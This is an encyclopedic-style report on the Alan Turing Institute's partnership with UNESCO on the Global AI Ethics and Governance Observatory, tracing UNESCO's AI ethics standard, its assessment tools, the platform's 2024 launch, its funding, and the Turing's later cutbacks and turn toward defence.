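# The Alan Turing Institute's partnership with UNESCO on the Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory

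## UNESCO's AI ethics standard and the Turing's route to it, up to 2023

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory (the Observatory) is an online platform about how countries govern artificial intelligence (AI). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched it in February 2024. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies; and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy that supported the work. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) lists all four as collaborators.

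UNESCO had wanted an observatory for some time before the Turing was named as a partner. The idea goes back to the AI ethics standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, and to the difficulty of getting countries to act on a non-binding text.

### The Recommendation

On 23 November 2021, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). The conference had asked for such a text two years earlier. According to Computer Weekly, a group of 24 AI specialists wrote the first draft, which was released in May 2020 and then went to public consultation. Computer Weekly also reports that the UK and China were among the states that adopted the final version.

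A recommendation is weaker than a treaty. States do not ratify it, and in the published text of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), UNESCO's General Conference recommends only that member states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through laws or other measures that fit their own constitutions. The provisions are still broad, covering four values (human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies), ten principles such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, and eleven policy areas, including data, gender, labour and health.

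Some provisions are specific. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Humans should, as a rule, make life-and-death decisions, and states should ensure that a person or legal entity is always responsible for an AI system. People should be told when an algorithm has been used in a decision about their rights, and should be able to ask for the reasons. Much of the rest is worded more loosely, with phrases such as "should promote" and "should encourage", so an outsider would often struggle to tell whether a country had complied.

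The chapter on monitoring therefore matters most for the Observatory. Under it, states do the monitoring themselves and UNESCO supports them. UNESCO can develop separate methods for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, how ready a country is, and whether AI ethics policies work. It can also strengthen research and reporting on those policies, and collect and share data, studies and examples of good practice.

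Paragraph 134 of the same chapter does name an "AI ethics observatory", among the mechanisms that member states "may wish to consider". The others include ethics commissions and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms try out new systems). This is a weak mandate for UNESCO's own platform, because the paragraph is about what states might choose to use. The task of collecting and spreading information is a stronger basis for it. UNESCO soon took up the idea of an observatory. Squicciarini (2022), writing for UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, listed an "Observatory of Ethical AI" among the organisation's ways of assisting member states, in slides for a presentation on 25 May 2022.

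### Assessing a country and assessing a system

UNESCO launched the first two of the promised methods in Prague on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a long questionnaire about a country. UNESCO's staff drafted it, and a High-Level Expert Group of more than 20 people discussed the draft in five sub-groups, one for each of the RAM's dimensions. These are a country's laws and regulation, its society and culture, its economy, its science and education, and its technology and infrastructure. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) combines open questions with figures. The legal part begins with whether the country has a national AI strategy, then covers whether that strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and a body in charge of it. The infrastructure part includes the share of people who use the internet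 and the distance to the nearest data centre. Many of the figures are already in public datasets, so UNESCO can fill them in beforehand and let the country update them.

UNESCO's outline for its field offices shows how an assessment should run, although it allows for local variation:

1. UNESCO settles on a country, after consulting its field offices or receiving a request from the government.
2. It seeks political support at a high level, because the assessors will need data from ministries. At the same time it forms a National Stakeholder Team, ideally with people from UNESCO, the ministries, universities, civil society and business.
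3. It may hire a local consultant or partner organisation to coordinate the team and pull its answers together.
4. A national launch event follows, at which UNESCO trains the team and the participants agree on a plan.
5. The team may hold a workshop halfway through, to see which data are missing.
6. Near the end it presents a draft report to a wider group and takes comments.
7. UNESCO and the team circulate the final report in the country, and UNESCO publishes it on its observatory.

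Who leads the assessment is less clear than this list suggests. The body of UNESCO's document assigns it to an independent consultant or research organisation, supported by the national team, but the annex puts the national team in charge and makes the consultant optional. That team includes ministries, so the choice affects how far readers can treat a country report as an independent judgement.

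The report describes where the country stands on each dimension. In consultation with the country, UNESCO also draws up a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), for instance, is 57 pages long. Countries can repeat the exercise later to track their progress. UNESCO wants governments to learn from one another's reports, though it does not intend the results as a ranking. In 2023 it was planning to share the findings on its "Global Observatory", which did not yet exist.

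UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (EIA, 2023) is a tool for assessing one AI system at a time. It is mainly for public officials who buy AI, since purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services, but companies that develop AI can use it too. An official first answers scoping questions about what the system is for, whether something simpler than AI would do the job, whether the system could be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, who is responsible for each part of the project, and which groups the system will affect.

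The official then works through the principles of the Recommendation. For each one, the form has questions about safeguards, such as how the project team would know if someone had corrupted the training data, and tables for possible benefits and harms. The team judges each possible harm by how serious and how likely it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, and whether those people could recover from it. Officials will not know all the answers, so UNESCO suggests that they put some of the questions to bidders in the tender. It also encourages them to publish the form and wants them to revisit it regularly once the system is in use.

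The two tools can produce quite different results for the same country. A government with an AI strategy, a data protection law and fast networks may still buy a system that makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another. The RAM is too coarse to detect this problem. The EIA is designed to detect it, but an official who completes one learns little about whether the country has the laws or staff to act on the result. UNESCO treats the tools as complements, and its outline for the RAM includes a presentation of the EIA to the national team at the closing workshop.

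Parts of the EIA came from the Turing. UNESCO reproduced the institute's "positionality matrix", a chart that project teams use to consider how their backgrounds limit what they notice. It also adopted the institute's template for planning consultation with affected groups and adapted two Turing tables, one for grading the severity of a harm from moderate to catastrophic and the other for grading how far people can recover. The EIA's bibliography lists a 2022 proposal by Leslie, Burr, Aitken and colleagues for assuring that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

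This is good evidence that the Turing's methods had reached UNESCO before the Observatory opened, but weaker evidence of a partnership. UNESCO said its approach was to borrow from existing tools and credit them, and it drew on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems in the same way. It could have used published Turing material without any agreement with the institute.

### The Turing and its ethics researchers

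Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick) set up the Turing in 2015 as a joint venture with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). It began with data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. Its main funder is the British state. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, finances the institute through EPSRC, according to UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*. Companies and foundations also pay for some of its projects.

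The ethics researchers who later worked on the Observatory belonged to the Turing's public policy programme, which began in May 2018. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023), the programme had more than 55 researchers based at the Turing and over 90 projects, and more than 100 public bodies, including government departments, regulators, police forces and international organisations, had approached it for help.

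The Turing's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, from 2019, is the UK government's official guidance on the responsible design and use of AI in the public sector. A year later the Turing and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published joint guidance on how to explain decisions made with AI. In its strategy the Alan Turing Institute (2023) calls its own public sector guidance "first-of-its-kind". The official status of the 2019 guidance is better established than that claim, and was probably more useful to an organisation like UNESCO, which needed people who had already turned ethical principles into instructions for civil servants.

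The Turing also had recent experience running an online resource with partners. In October 2022 it launched the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Within months the Hub had a searchable database of over 300 AI standards and a series of webinars, workshops and training sessions. No public document connects the Hub with the Observatory, but the two are clearly similar.

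David Leslie, the Turing's Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research, links most of this together. He wrote the 2019 guidance and was a principal co-author of the 2020 guidance, according to SXSW London's speaker biography, *David Leslie*. He was also Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London. He had previously taught at Princeton, Yale and Harvard, according to Queen Mary's *Professor David Leslie*.

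Leslie had worked with the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, since 2020. In 2022 he became Specialist Advisor to its Committee on AI, which was drafting a convention on AI, and his team at the Turing supported him in that work. At UNESCO he sat on the High-Level Expert Group, which had advised on the RAM and steers the implementation of the Recommendation.

Leslie's seat on the group is the most direct personal tie between the Turing and UNESCO before the launch, and it helps explain the Turing's later involvement. It is limited evidence of an institutional link, however, because members act in their individual capacity, so Leslie did not hold the seat on the Turing's behalf. His biographies also do not give the date he joined.

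### Contacts before the launch

In a brochure on the Recommendation, UNESCO (2023) described a planned digital platform that would be a "one-stop-shop" for analysis of ethical AI around the world and for lessons countries learned as they put the Recommendation into practice. Gabriela Ramos, the Assistant Director-General who led UNESCO's work on the subject, wrote in the foreword that work was under way to launch it. The brochure does not mention the Turing. The platform was then called the Global Observatory on the Ethics of AI, and the word "governance" was added later.

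On 2 November 2023, the second day of the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Ramos and Leslie appeared together at a public event at Queen Mary in London, "AI at a Turning Point: How Can We Create Equitable AI Governance Futures?". Leslie led the event, which the university organised with the Turing, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI and the Big Innovation Centre. The summit focused on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The organisers of the Queen Mary event wanted a wider discussion, and the programme covered children's rights, data justice and how to include more of the world in international AI governance.

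Leslie gave the opening remarks with Cosmina Dorobantu, a director of the Turing's public policy programme. According to the running order in Queen Mary University of London's *Featured news stories*, Ramos then spoke for a little over 20 minutes and took questions. She argued that people had treated AI as a technological matter when it is a societal one, and that "inequalities in the upstream contribute to the inequalities in the downstream". The university's *Professor David Leslie Leads AI Fringe Event putting Children’s rights and inequality* reports that she meant that computing power, skills and infrastructure are concentrated in few places. Leslie complained that too little attention had gone to the ethics of AI systems that affect children.

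The event also launched the Turing's AI Ethics and Governance in Practice programme, a series of eight workbooks that update and expand the 2019 guidance. The Ministry of Justice, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office had helped to pilot them. Three months before the Observatory opened, UNESCO's senior official on AI ethics was giving the keynote at an event where the Turing presented its main ethics project for government. *AI at a Turning Point*, Queen Mary University of London's report of the day, does not mention an observatory or any joint project with UNESCO. The two sides plainly knew each other, and with the launch so close, it is a reasonable guess that they were already building the platform together.

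No known agreement or announcement dates the start of the partnership, and the Turing's annual report for 2023–24 describes the collaboration without saying when it began. UNESCO did publicise other arrangements of the period. For example, GCED Clearinghouse (2023) reported on 27 June 2023 that UNESCO and the European Commission had just signed a €4 million agreement to help the least developed countries write national AI legislation.

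Judging by the Turing's annual reports, most of the joint work probably took place after March 2023. In the report for the year to March 2023, the section on work with policy makers covers Leslie's role at the Council of Europe at some length but mentions no UNESCO project. In the next year's report, the Observatory comes first in the equivalent section. However, these sections cover only selected highlights, so an early-stage project could easily have been left out.

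## Building and launching the Observatory, up to February 2024

The Alan Turing Institute gives the fullest account of its work on the Observatory in a single sentence of its 2023–24 annual report. It says that ethics researchers from its public policy programme co-developed the platform, designed its "core components and visual identity" and coordinated the involvement of civil society organisations. It does not name the researchers or the organisations, or date the work. Leslie is the only member of the Turing's staff named in connection with the platform in other accounts of the launch, which mention him as one of the people who presented it.

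### Designing the platform

The Turing probably uses "core components" to mean the main parts of the website and how they fit together. Someone had to decide whether each country would have its own page, what would go on it, where research from outside experts would sit, and how a civil servant would find out what a neighbouring government had done. These choices matter because the site is supposed to help countries learn from each other. If Chile's page opened with data protection law and Senegal's with internet access, readers would struggle to compare them.

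The Turing's sentence is good evidence that its researchers made many of these choices, but they probably did not make all of them. UNESCO had already settled much of the content through the RAM, and a country page would naturally follow the RAM's five dimensions. The platform is also on UNESCO's website, so UNESCO's staff almost certainly helped decide what went online. It is not known who wrote the software.

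A visual identity usually means a logo, colours, typefaces and page layouts. Ethics researchers rarely do this work, and a professional designer may have helped them, although the Turing does not mention one.

ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue of UN projects, gives the only published start date for the Observatory, December 2023. The launch followed two months later, which is very little time to design a website, fill it and bring in civil society groups. UNESCO had also been planning an observatory since at least 2022. December 2023 is therefore more likely to be when the project formally began than when design work started.

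The same catalogue entry is poor evidence about who built the platform. It lists the Turing first among 11 academic partners, including Harvard, MIT and the University of Ghana, but gives it no special role, which suggests a much smaller part than the Turing describes. However, ITU prints the same 11 names in the same order for another UNESCO project, a network of expert advisers called AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, so someone probably pasted a standard list of UNESCO's academic partners into both entries. The Observatory's entry also leaves out the McGovern Foundation and does not mention ITU by name, even though ITU published the catalogue.

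### Involving civil society organisations

For the Turing's researchers, coordinating civil society organisations could have meant finding rights groups and charities with an interest in AI, asking them what they wanted from the platform, inviting them to events or collecting material from them. There is no public record of a consultation for the Observatory, and no organisation is known to have taken part through the Turing. The researchers did have relevant experience, since UNESCO had already used the Turing's template for planning consultations when it wrote the EIA.

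One civil society project for the Observatory is documented in detail, and it was run by people outside the Turing Institute. Before the launch, UNESCO and Achim Rosemann of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge were developing an open online directory of civil society organisations that work on AI, data and digital technology. UNESCO planned to put it on the Observatory. The directory was for non-governmental and grassroots groups that operate independently of the state and the market. Each would get a short description, a link to its website and a contact address, so that international bodies, researchers, companies or other campaigners could find it. UNESCO wanted a balance between regions as far as possible, and groups that work in a range of languages.

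According to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Achim Rosemann*, the directory was funded by UNESCO and by a 2022 UKRI grant through De Montfort University, where Rosemann used to be a senior research fellow. UKRI also funds the Turing, but this was a separate grant for a project Rosemann led. UNESCO does not mention the Turing in its description of the directory.

The directory already had its own leader and funding, so the Turing's researchers probably did something else, such as consulting organisations about the design. They may have helped with the directory without getting credit. Accounts of the launch do not list the directory among the platform's features, so it was probably not ready by February 2024.

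### The platform at launch

The most detailed early description of the platform is *UNESCO launches Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory* (2024), which appeared on 13 February on lifelong-learning.lu, a Luxembourg website about adult learning. The text came from the Digital Skills & Jobs Platform. Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, also published it, so the two versions should count as one source.

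The platform's country profiles gave a snapshot of AI and its governance in each country, drawn mainly from the RAM. According to ITU, UNESCO planned to host the results from every country that took part in the RAM. About 50 countries were already using the method at the launch, according to GOV.SI's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*, the Slovenian government's account of the day, but only four were in the first group to share their results. The Turing can plausibly claim to have designed the profiles, as one of the platform's core components, but nobody credits it with the assessments.

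The site also had global statistics on reported AI incidents, national AI strategies, private investment in AI and AI patent applications. The description on lifelong-learning.lu does not credit these figures to the Turing or anyone else. Readers would need to know their source, because such numbers are easy to misread. A country where journalists watch AI closely will probably have more reported incidents, even if its systems are no worse than those elsewhere. A count of national strategies is also crude, since a strategy can exist without a budget or anyone to carry it out. The RAM asks about both, so the country profiles could in principle correct the impression the statistics give.

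The AI Ethics and Governance Lab was the section where outside experts could contribute research, case studies and policy recommendations. The early accounts do not mention a Turing publication in the Lab, or any role for the institute in editing it or choosing its authors, so the Turing may have designed the section without contributing to it. If any part of the Observatory did contain the Turing's own research at the launch, it was probably the Lab, given how much guidance the institute had already written for governments.

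It is also unclear how complete the site was. That day, the Slovenian government wrote on GOV.SI that the Observatory was "being set up" and would collect country assessments, good practices and studies. The government still used the platform's older name.

### Who produced Chile's profile

Chile was the first country to complete the RAM and a country report. It was in the first group of countries on the Observatory, with Senegal, Brazil and Morocco, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. Chile is the best case for working out who did what, because UNESCO and the consultants have both described how they carried out the assessment.

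The consultants came from the firm Foresight. UNESCO credits them in the acknowledgements to its *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) with helping to run the RAM and the steering committee, preparing the diagnosis and drafting the report. Chile's science ministry coordinated workshops around the country and gathered information, and other ministries supplied facts about their own areas. More than 200 people attended roundtables in six regions and more than 100 experts joined online.

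Foresight Consulting (2024) gives a similar account and adds detail about how the government behaved. The steering committee of officials from different ministries dates from 4 August 2023. It was hard to get answers from officials individually, but in a group they were eager to talk about their AI projects, as long as nobody presented the exercise as an evaluation. The science ministry backed the assessment because it already wanted to update Chile's national AI policy. This led to good cooperation, but it also means that Chile's profile draws on an exercise in which the government had a stake and for which it supplied much of the evidence.

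The findings are still fairly frank about what Chile lacked. The country had fast networks and a national AI policy, but it spent only 0.34% of GDP on research and development in 2020. It did not yet have rules for government purchases of AI systems or a way for people harmed by such systems to get redress, although the government was working on some of these gaps. The consultation also picked up regional differences that an institute in London could hardly have found through desk research. People in the north talked about AI in mining, and people in the south about its effects on the environment.

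The acknowledgements list individual consultants, about ten government bodies and the McGovern Foundation, but not the Turing. The list is long enough that omitting a national institute that had contributed would be surprising, though possible. The Turing's only link to Chile's profile is probably the page template. Its researchers had designed the platform's core components, which very likely included a template for country pages.

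The Observatory's figure for Chile's research spending comes from a report that Foresight drafted using a questionnaire designed by UNESCO. The Turing probably shaped the structure of the page the figure appears on, but it would be wrong to cite the figure as a Turing finding. The same caution applies to Senegal, Brazil and Morocco, although it is less clear what the platform had on them at the launch. UNESCO described Chile's report as only the first stage of a project covering all four countries.

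### The McGovern Foundation's money

That four-country project was a partnership with the McGovern Foundation, so the first countries on the Observatory were the ones whose assessments the foundation was already supporting. Its funding probably affected what visitors saw at the launch more than any decision about the website did.

On 20 December 2023, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) announced the foundation's giving for the year, including $1.5 million to UNESCO "to promote ethical governance of AI". This grant was tied with three others as the largest on the list. A year later, the foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) included another $1.5 million to UNESCO for work on ethical AI governance through "civil society networks, policy frameworks, and knowledge resources".

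Neither grant description mentions the Observatory. The 2024 grant's purpose is the closer match, since the platform is a knowledge resource and was meant to involve civil society. But that grant was part of the foundation's 2024 giving, so it is unlikely to have funded design work in 2023. The 2023 grant fits the timing better, though some or all of it may have gone to country assessments, and it may not have been the foundation's first grant for this work. UNESCO had been working on Chile's assessment for about a year when it published the report, so the project was under way well before the December announcement.

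The Turing does not appear as a recipient in 2023 or 2024. The foundation funded other British organisations directly in 2023, including the Open Data Institute, which received $250,000. It could presumably have funded the Turing directly too.

These lists don't rule out indirect funding, because they show who received a grant but not how the recipient used it. UNESCO could have paid the Turing for design work out of its $1.5 million, or the Turing could have covered its researchers' time from its own budget. The Turing's annual report gives amounts for some of its other partnerships, such as more than $4 million from the Gates Foundation for research on digital identity systems, but its entry on the Observatory gives none. Without a contract or project accounts, nobody outside the partnership can tell what the Turing's work cost or who paid for it.

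The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025) lists no 2025 grant to UNESCO. The foundation still supported the UN that year, giving $1 million to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UNESCO may also have still been spending its earlier grants, so the lack of a new one does not prove that the foundation had withdrawn.

### The launch in Slovenia

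UNESCO presented the Observatory on 5 February 2024, at its second Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. Slovenia hosted the two-day forum at the Brdo Congress Centre in Kranj, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Slovenia Hosts 2nd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and more than 600 people from nearly 70 countries took part.

The first morning was about the RAM. Vilas Dhar moderated a panel in which representatives of Chile, Senegal, Jamaica, the United States and several other countries described how ready their countries were. According to GOV.SI, Dhar was a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. He was also president of the funder, the McGovern Foundation.

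Ramos of UNESCO, Leslie of the Turing and Reinhard Scholl of ITU presented the Observatory right after lunch, in what the Slovenian government calls a quick discussion before the official opening. Scholl was in charge of the programme for AI for Good, ITU's series of AI events. The audience had spent the morning hearing about the assessments that the platform was supposed to publish.

Accounts of the partnership differ in how much of the credit they give to each partner:

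| Source | UNESCO | The Turing | ITU | McGovern Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.SI | Setting up the platform | Cooperating with UNESCO | Cooperating with UNESCO | Not mentioned as a partner |
| Queen Mary University of London | Co-developer | Co-developer | Co-developer | Supporter |
| Alan Turing Institute | Launched the platform; collaborator | Collaborator; its researchers co-developed the platform | Collaborator | Collaborator |

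These versions are compatible, since UNESCO could have owned and led the project while the Turing did a large share of the design. But the Slovenian government, which had no obvious reason to promote one partner over another, describes UNESCO as being in charge. The more equal descriptions come from the Turing and from Queen Mary, which also employs Leslie and had an interest in his success. Queen Mary's article describes him as "co-launching" the Observatory and, in the headline, as galvanising support for it.

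The Slovenian account independently confirms that the Turing was a partner and that Leslie helped to present the platform. Only the Turing's own account supports the more specific claims about core components, visual identity and civil society, though these are modest and practical, which makes them easier to believe. ITU's contribution is even less clear, since none of these accounts describes a particular task it carried out.

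Ramos and Leslie also stressed different purposes for the Observatory. According to lifelong-learning.lu, Ramos said that governments had moved from asking whether to regulate AI to asking how, and that the Observatory would start to provide some of the answers. The country profiles and the RAM are well suited to helping officials in this way.

Leslie talked more about who gets to take part. He told Queen Mary University of London that the Observatory would give more of a voice to people who had "not yet sufficiently been included" when countries discuss AI ethics. He also wanted it to make responsible practices, such as ethical impact assessment, visible, and he called the platform "a step" towards AI that serves society.

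His aim fits the Turing's job of coordinating civil society organisations, and it helps that the first four countries were all in Latin America and Africa. The platform was less suited to his aim at this stage, because its main parts were for government assessments, statistics and expert research. A small rights group in Dakar or Santiago had no obvious place there until the directory was ready.

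## The platform and the partnership after the launch, 2024 to 2026

Nine months after the launch, the Observatory was still building the directory of civil society organisations and was also designing a "Responsible and Ethical AI Platform" for UNESCO's expert networks, Werner (2024) reported on 14 November in *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide*. He added that more than 55 countries were taking part in the RAM and that comprehensive findings would come out soon.

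Werner wrote for the blog of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. He lists the same four partners as the Turing does and quotes the phrase "living resource", so he was probably working from an announcement by one of them, though neither UNESCO nor the Turing is known to have published one. His headline is about expansion, but most of what he describes had not yet happened.

### What became of the additions

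About 50 countries were using the RAM at the launch, and more than 70 had taken part by the end of June 2025, according to The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025). Nobody credits the Turing with any of this work. The totals do not show how many full profiles a visitor to the Observatory could read, because a country can take part for a long time before it has a report to publish.

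UNESCO's staff would have had to run the directory and update it regularly, even if the Turing's researchers had helped to find organisations for it. Under UNESCO's plan, organisations that wanted an entry would write to its AI ethics office, and they could withdraw at any time. UNESCO could also remove a group that no longer met the criteria, for example because it promoted racist or violent extremist views. There is no public confirmation that the directory ever opened.

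Even less is known about the Responsible and Ethical AI Platform. Werner describes it as a place where members of UNESCO's networks could exchange good practices and develop governance standards. These networks include Women4Ethical AI, which works for the equal representation of women in the design and use of AI, and the Business Council for Ethics of AI. There is no record that the Turing designed this part of the Observatory's website, although it would have been a natural choice because it had designed the core.

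### AI Ethics Experts Without Borders

The new platform was also meant to serve AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, which UNESCO launched at the same forum as the Observatory. This is a pool of people who have designed or carried out AI policy, including consultants, academics, civil servants and people from industry. Governments can ask them for advice on putting the Recommendation into practice. According to ITU, the experts mainly use the RAM and the EIA.

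The European Commission helped to pay for the network. UNESCO committed to setting it up under their 2023 agreement, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations* mentions the Global Forum as another activity under the same partnership.

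ITU's catalogue of UN projects names the Turing among the network's academic partners, but only as part of a standard list that it also uses for the Observatory. The Observatory's entry is imprecise about other partners too. It gives the UN partner as "UN" and the government partners as the 70 or more states in the Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an alliance of countries that lead on implementing the text. Most of those governments are very unlikely to have worked on the website.

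Leslie is a more specific link. In February 2024 Queen Mary University of London announced that he would play "a leading role" in the network, but no later account describes what he did there. The Turing may have contributed more through its methods than through its staff. Parts of the EIA came from the Turing, so an official helped by one of UNESCO's experts may well be using the Turing's work without having dealt with the institute.

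### The civil society network of 2025

On 26 June 2025, at its third Global Forum, in Bangkok, UNESCO launched the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy (CSO means civil society organisation). Members could help decide what the network worked on, which made it closer to what Leslie had wanted from the Observatory than the directory, which only made groups easier to find.

The obstacles to their involvement were largely practical. Globethics (2025), a founding member, was surveying civil society and higher education networks at the time, and early results pointed to a lack of technical expertise, money and knowledge of how to take part. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, also said at the forum that many civil society groups were having trouble with funding, according to The Star.

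The Turing had no seat on the coordination group that led the network. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics* lists the group's 12 members, from organisations including Derechos Digitales in Chile, IT for Change in India and the Afriq'AI Institute in Morocco. One member worked for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. The Turing may still have been an ordinary member of the network, since the list covers only the coordination group.

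Achim Rosemann, the Cambridge researcher behind the directory, coordinated the network. According to the University of Cambridge, he was an expert consultant for UNESCO's Ethics of AI Unit from 2025 to 2026. Before the launch, the Turing was responsible for coordinating civil society organisations, and by mid-2025 Rosemann was doing very similar work as a UNESCO consultant. UNESCO may have taken this work over from the Turing, or the Turing's role may have ended once the site was online.

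The network was still active in 2026, and its members associated it with the Observatory. The Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis announced that it had become a "member" of the Observatory, and in the same notice called itself the only Greek member of "the network". Homo Digitalis' *Open Call on AI, Intellectual Property, and Culture* invited artists and civil society groups to help design a new collection of resources on those subjects, with a deadline of 16 March 2026. The Turing was not among the eight organisations that ran the project, but IT for Change and the Egyptian group EITESAL were, and both also had people in the network's coordination group.

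### The Turing cuts its projects

The Turing was shrinking its research programme while UNESCO was adding to the Observatory. The reduction began before ministers pressed the institute to concentrate on defence. An independent review in 2023 led the institute's main funder, EPSRC, to attach conditions to its support. UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended stable core funding and set out how the institute should improve its governance. It linked a £100 million investment to three areas, which did not include ethics: health, environment and sustainability, and defence and national security.

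EPSRC awarded the £100 million in May 2024 for the five years to March 2029. Over the following year, the Turing reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*. Jean Innes, then the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had learned it "must focus" to deliver value for the UK, and that the cuts did not reflect on the quality of the work.

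It is not known whether the Observatory was among the 78. If it was, the Turing could reasonably have counted it as complete, since the site was already online.

The Observatory lost its prominence. In the 2023–24 annual report it came first in the section on work with policy makers. The four case studies in the next year's report were about protecting infrastructure from cyber-attacks, small language models, weather forecasting and digital models of patients' hearts, and the description of the research programme did not mention the Observatory. Policy work now came under a "developing" function called Digital Society and Policy, which was to work "flexibly in response to demand". That could suit a government department with an urgent question, but it is less obviously suited to a website that needs steady attention for years, unless UNESCO kept asking for help.

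In March 2025 the Turing still had £0.6 million set aside for a programme on safe and ethical AI, down from £0.8 million a year earlier. The accounts do not link this money to Leslie's team or to UNESCO.

### Pressure to work on defence

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. Villegas (2025) reported on 7 July, in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*, that Kyle wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, with new leaders suited to those priorities. His main reasons were that Britain's AI capabilities were "critical" to its security, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, and that the institute needed to deliver value for money, as quoted in The Stack.

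Later that month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further and called for the institute to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up". It complained that the Turing had spread itself too thinly across subjects including health, the environment and ethics while ignoring defence, according to UKTN (2025). The complaint about breadth is fair, given that the Turing had just decided to end most of its projects. But it is much harder to accept that the Turing ignored defence, since the subsidiary that receives the income from its defence and security partnership brought in £14.4 million in the year to March 2025, nearly 30% of the institute's total income.

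Staff objected to the pressure and to how their managers were handling the changes. In August a group of them complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They warned that the institute could collapse because Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding, and they accused its leadership of a culture of "retaliation" and "defensiveness". The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that Gurr and Innes acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging" but did not directly address the accusations about culture. By 12 August the regulator was assessing the concerns, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

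Gurr promised that the institute would "step up at a time of national need", but said that defence should not be its "sole focus" and that some work on health and the environment would continue. The staff who had complained called this response "performative", and more redundancies were to come.

The policy of focusing the institute on defence stayed in place after Innes announced on 4 September that she was stepping down and Kyle lost the science brief in a reshuffle the same month. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) predicted that the institute would press on with defence. In April 2026 a UKRI review recommended a "clear, single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. The reviewers found "clear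 evidence of scientific excellence", as UKTN (2026) reported, so their doubts were mainly about the institute's purpose and the return on public money. UKRI wanted a new plan by September.

The new chief executive, George Williamson, had run the government unit that makes gadgets for the UK's spy agencies. In October 2026 he said that the Turing would focus mainly on national resilience, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). The public policy programme had studied online misinformation for years, so some of its research could fit this plan, but helping other countries apply a UN ethics standard would be harder to justify. The next month a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'*),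 so the institute has little reason to change course again.

### The ethics researchers

The Turing's ethics researchers had one of their clearest successes during the cuts. In December 2024 the institute announced that the Council of Europe had adopted its method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems on human rights, called the Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment. The Council meant the method to accompany its treaty on AI, where it plays roughly the same role as the EIA does for the Recommendation. The Turing describes the method as its own, but Queen Mary had earlier said that Leslie was leading efforts to "co-design" it, so others may have contributed.

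In 2024 the Turing still promoted itself abroad through this kind of work. For its booth at that year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN conference, it described itself as "a world leader in developing resources and frameworks for AI Ethics and Governance", according to the IGF.

Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, the co-directors of the public policy programme, left in July 2025, the month of Kyle's letter, as Greenberg reported. Their reasons are not public. Dorobantu had opened the Queen Mary event with Leslie in 2023, so the Turing lost someone who had dealt with UNESCO's senior official on AI ethics before the launch. It is unclear what happened to the rest of the ethics team, or whether Leslie still holds his joint post at the Turing. He sat on UNESCO's expert group as an individual, so he could in principle have kept advising UNESCO even if he had left the Turing.

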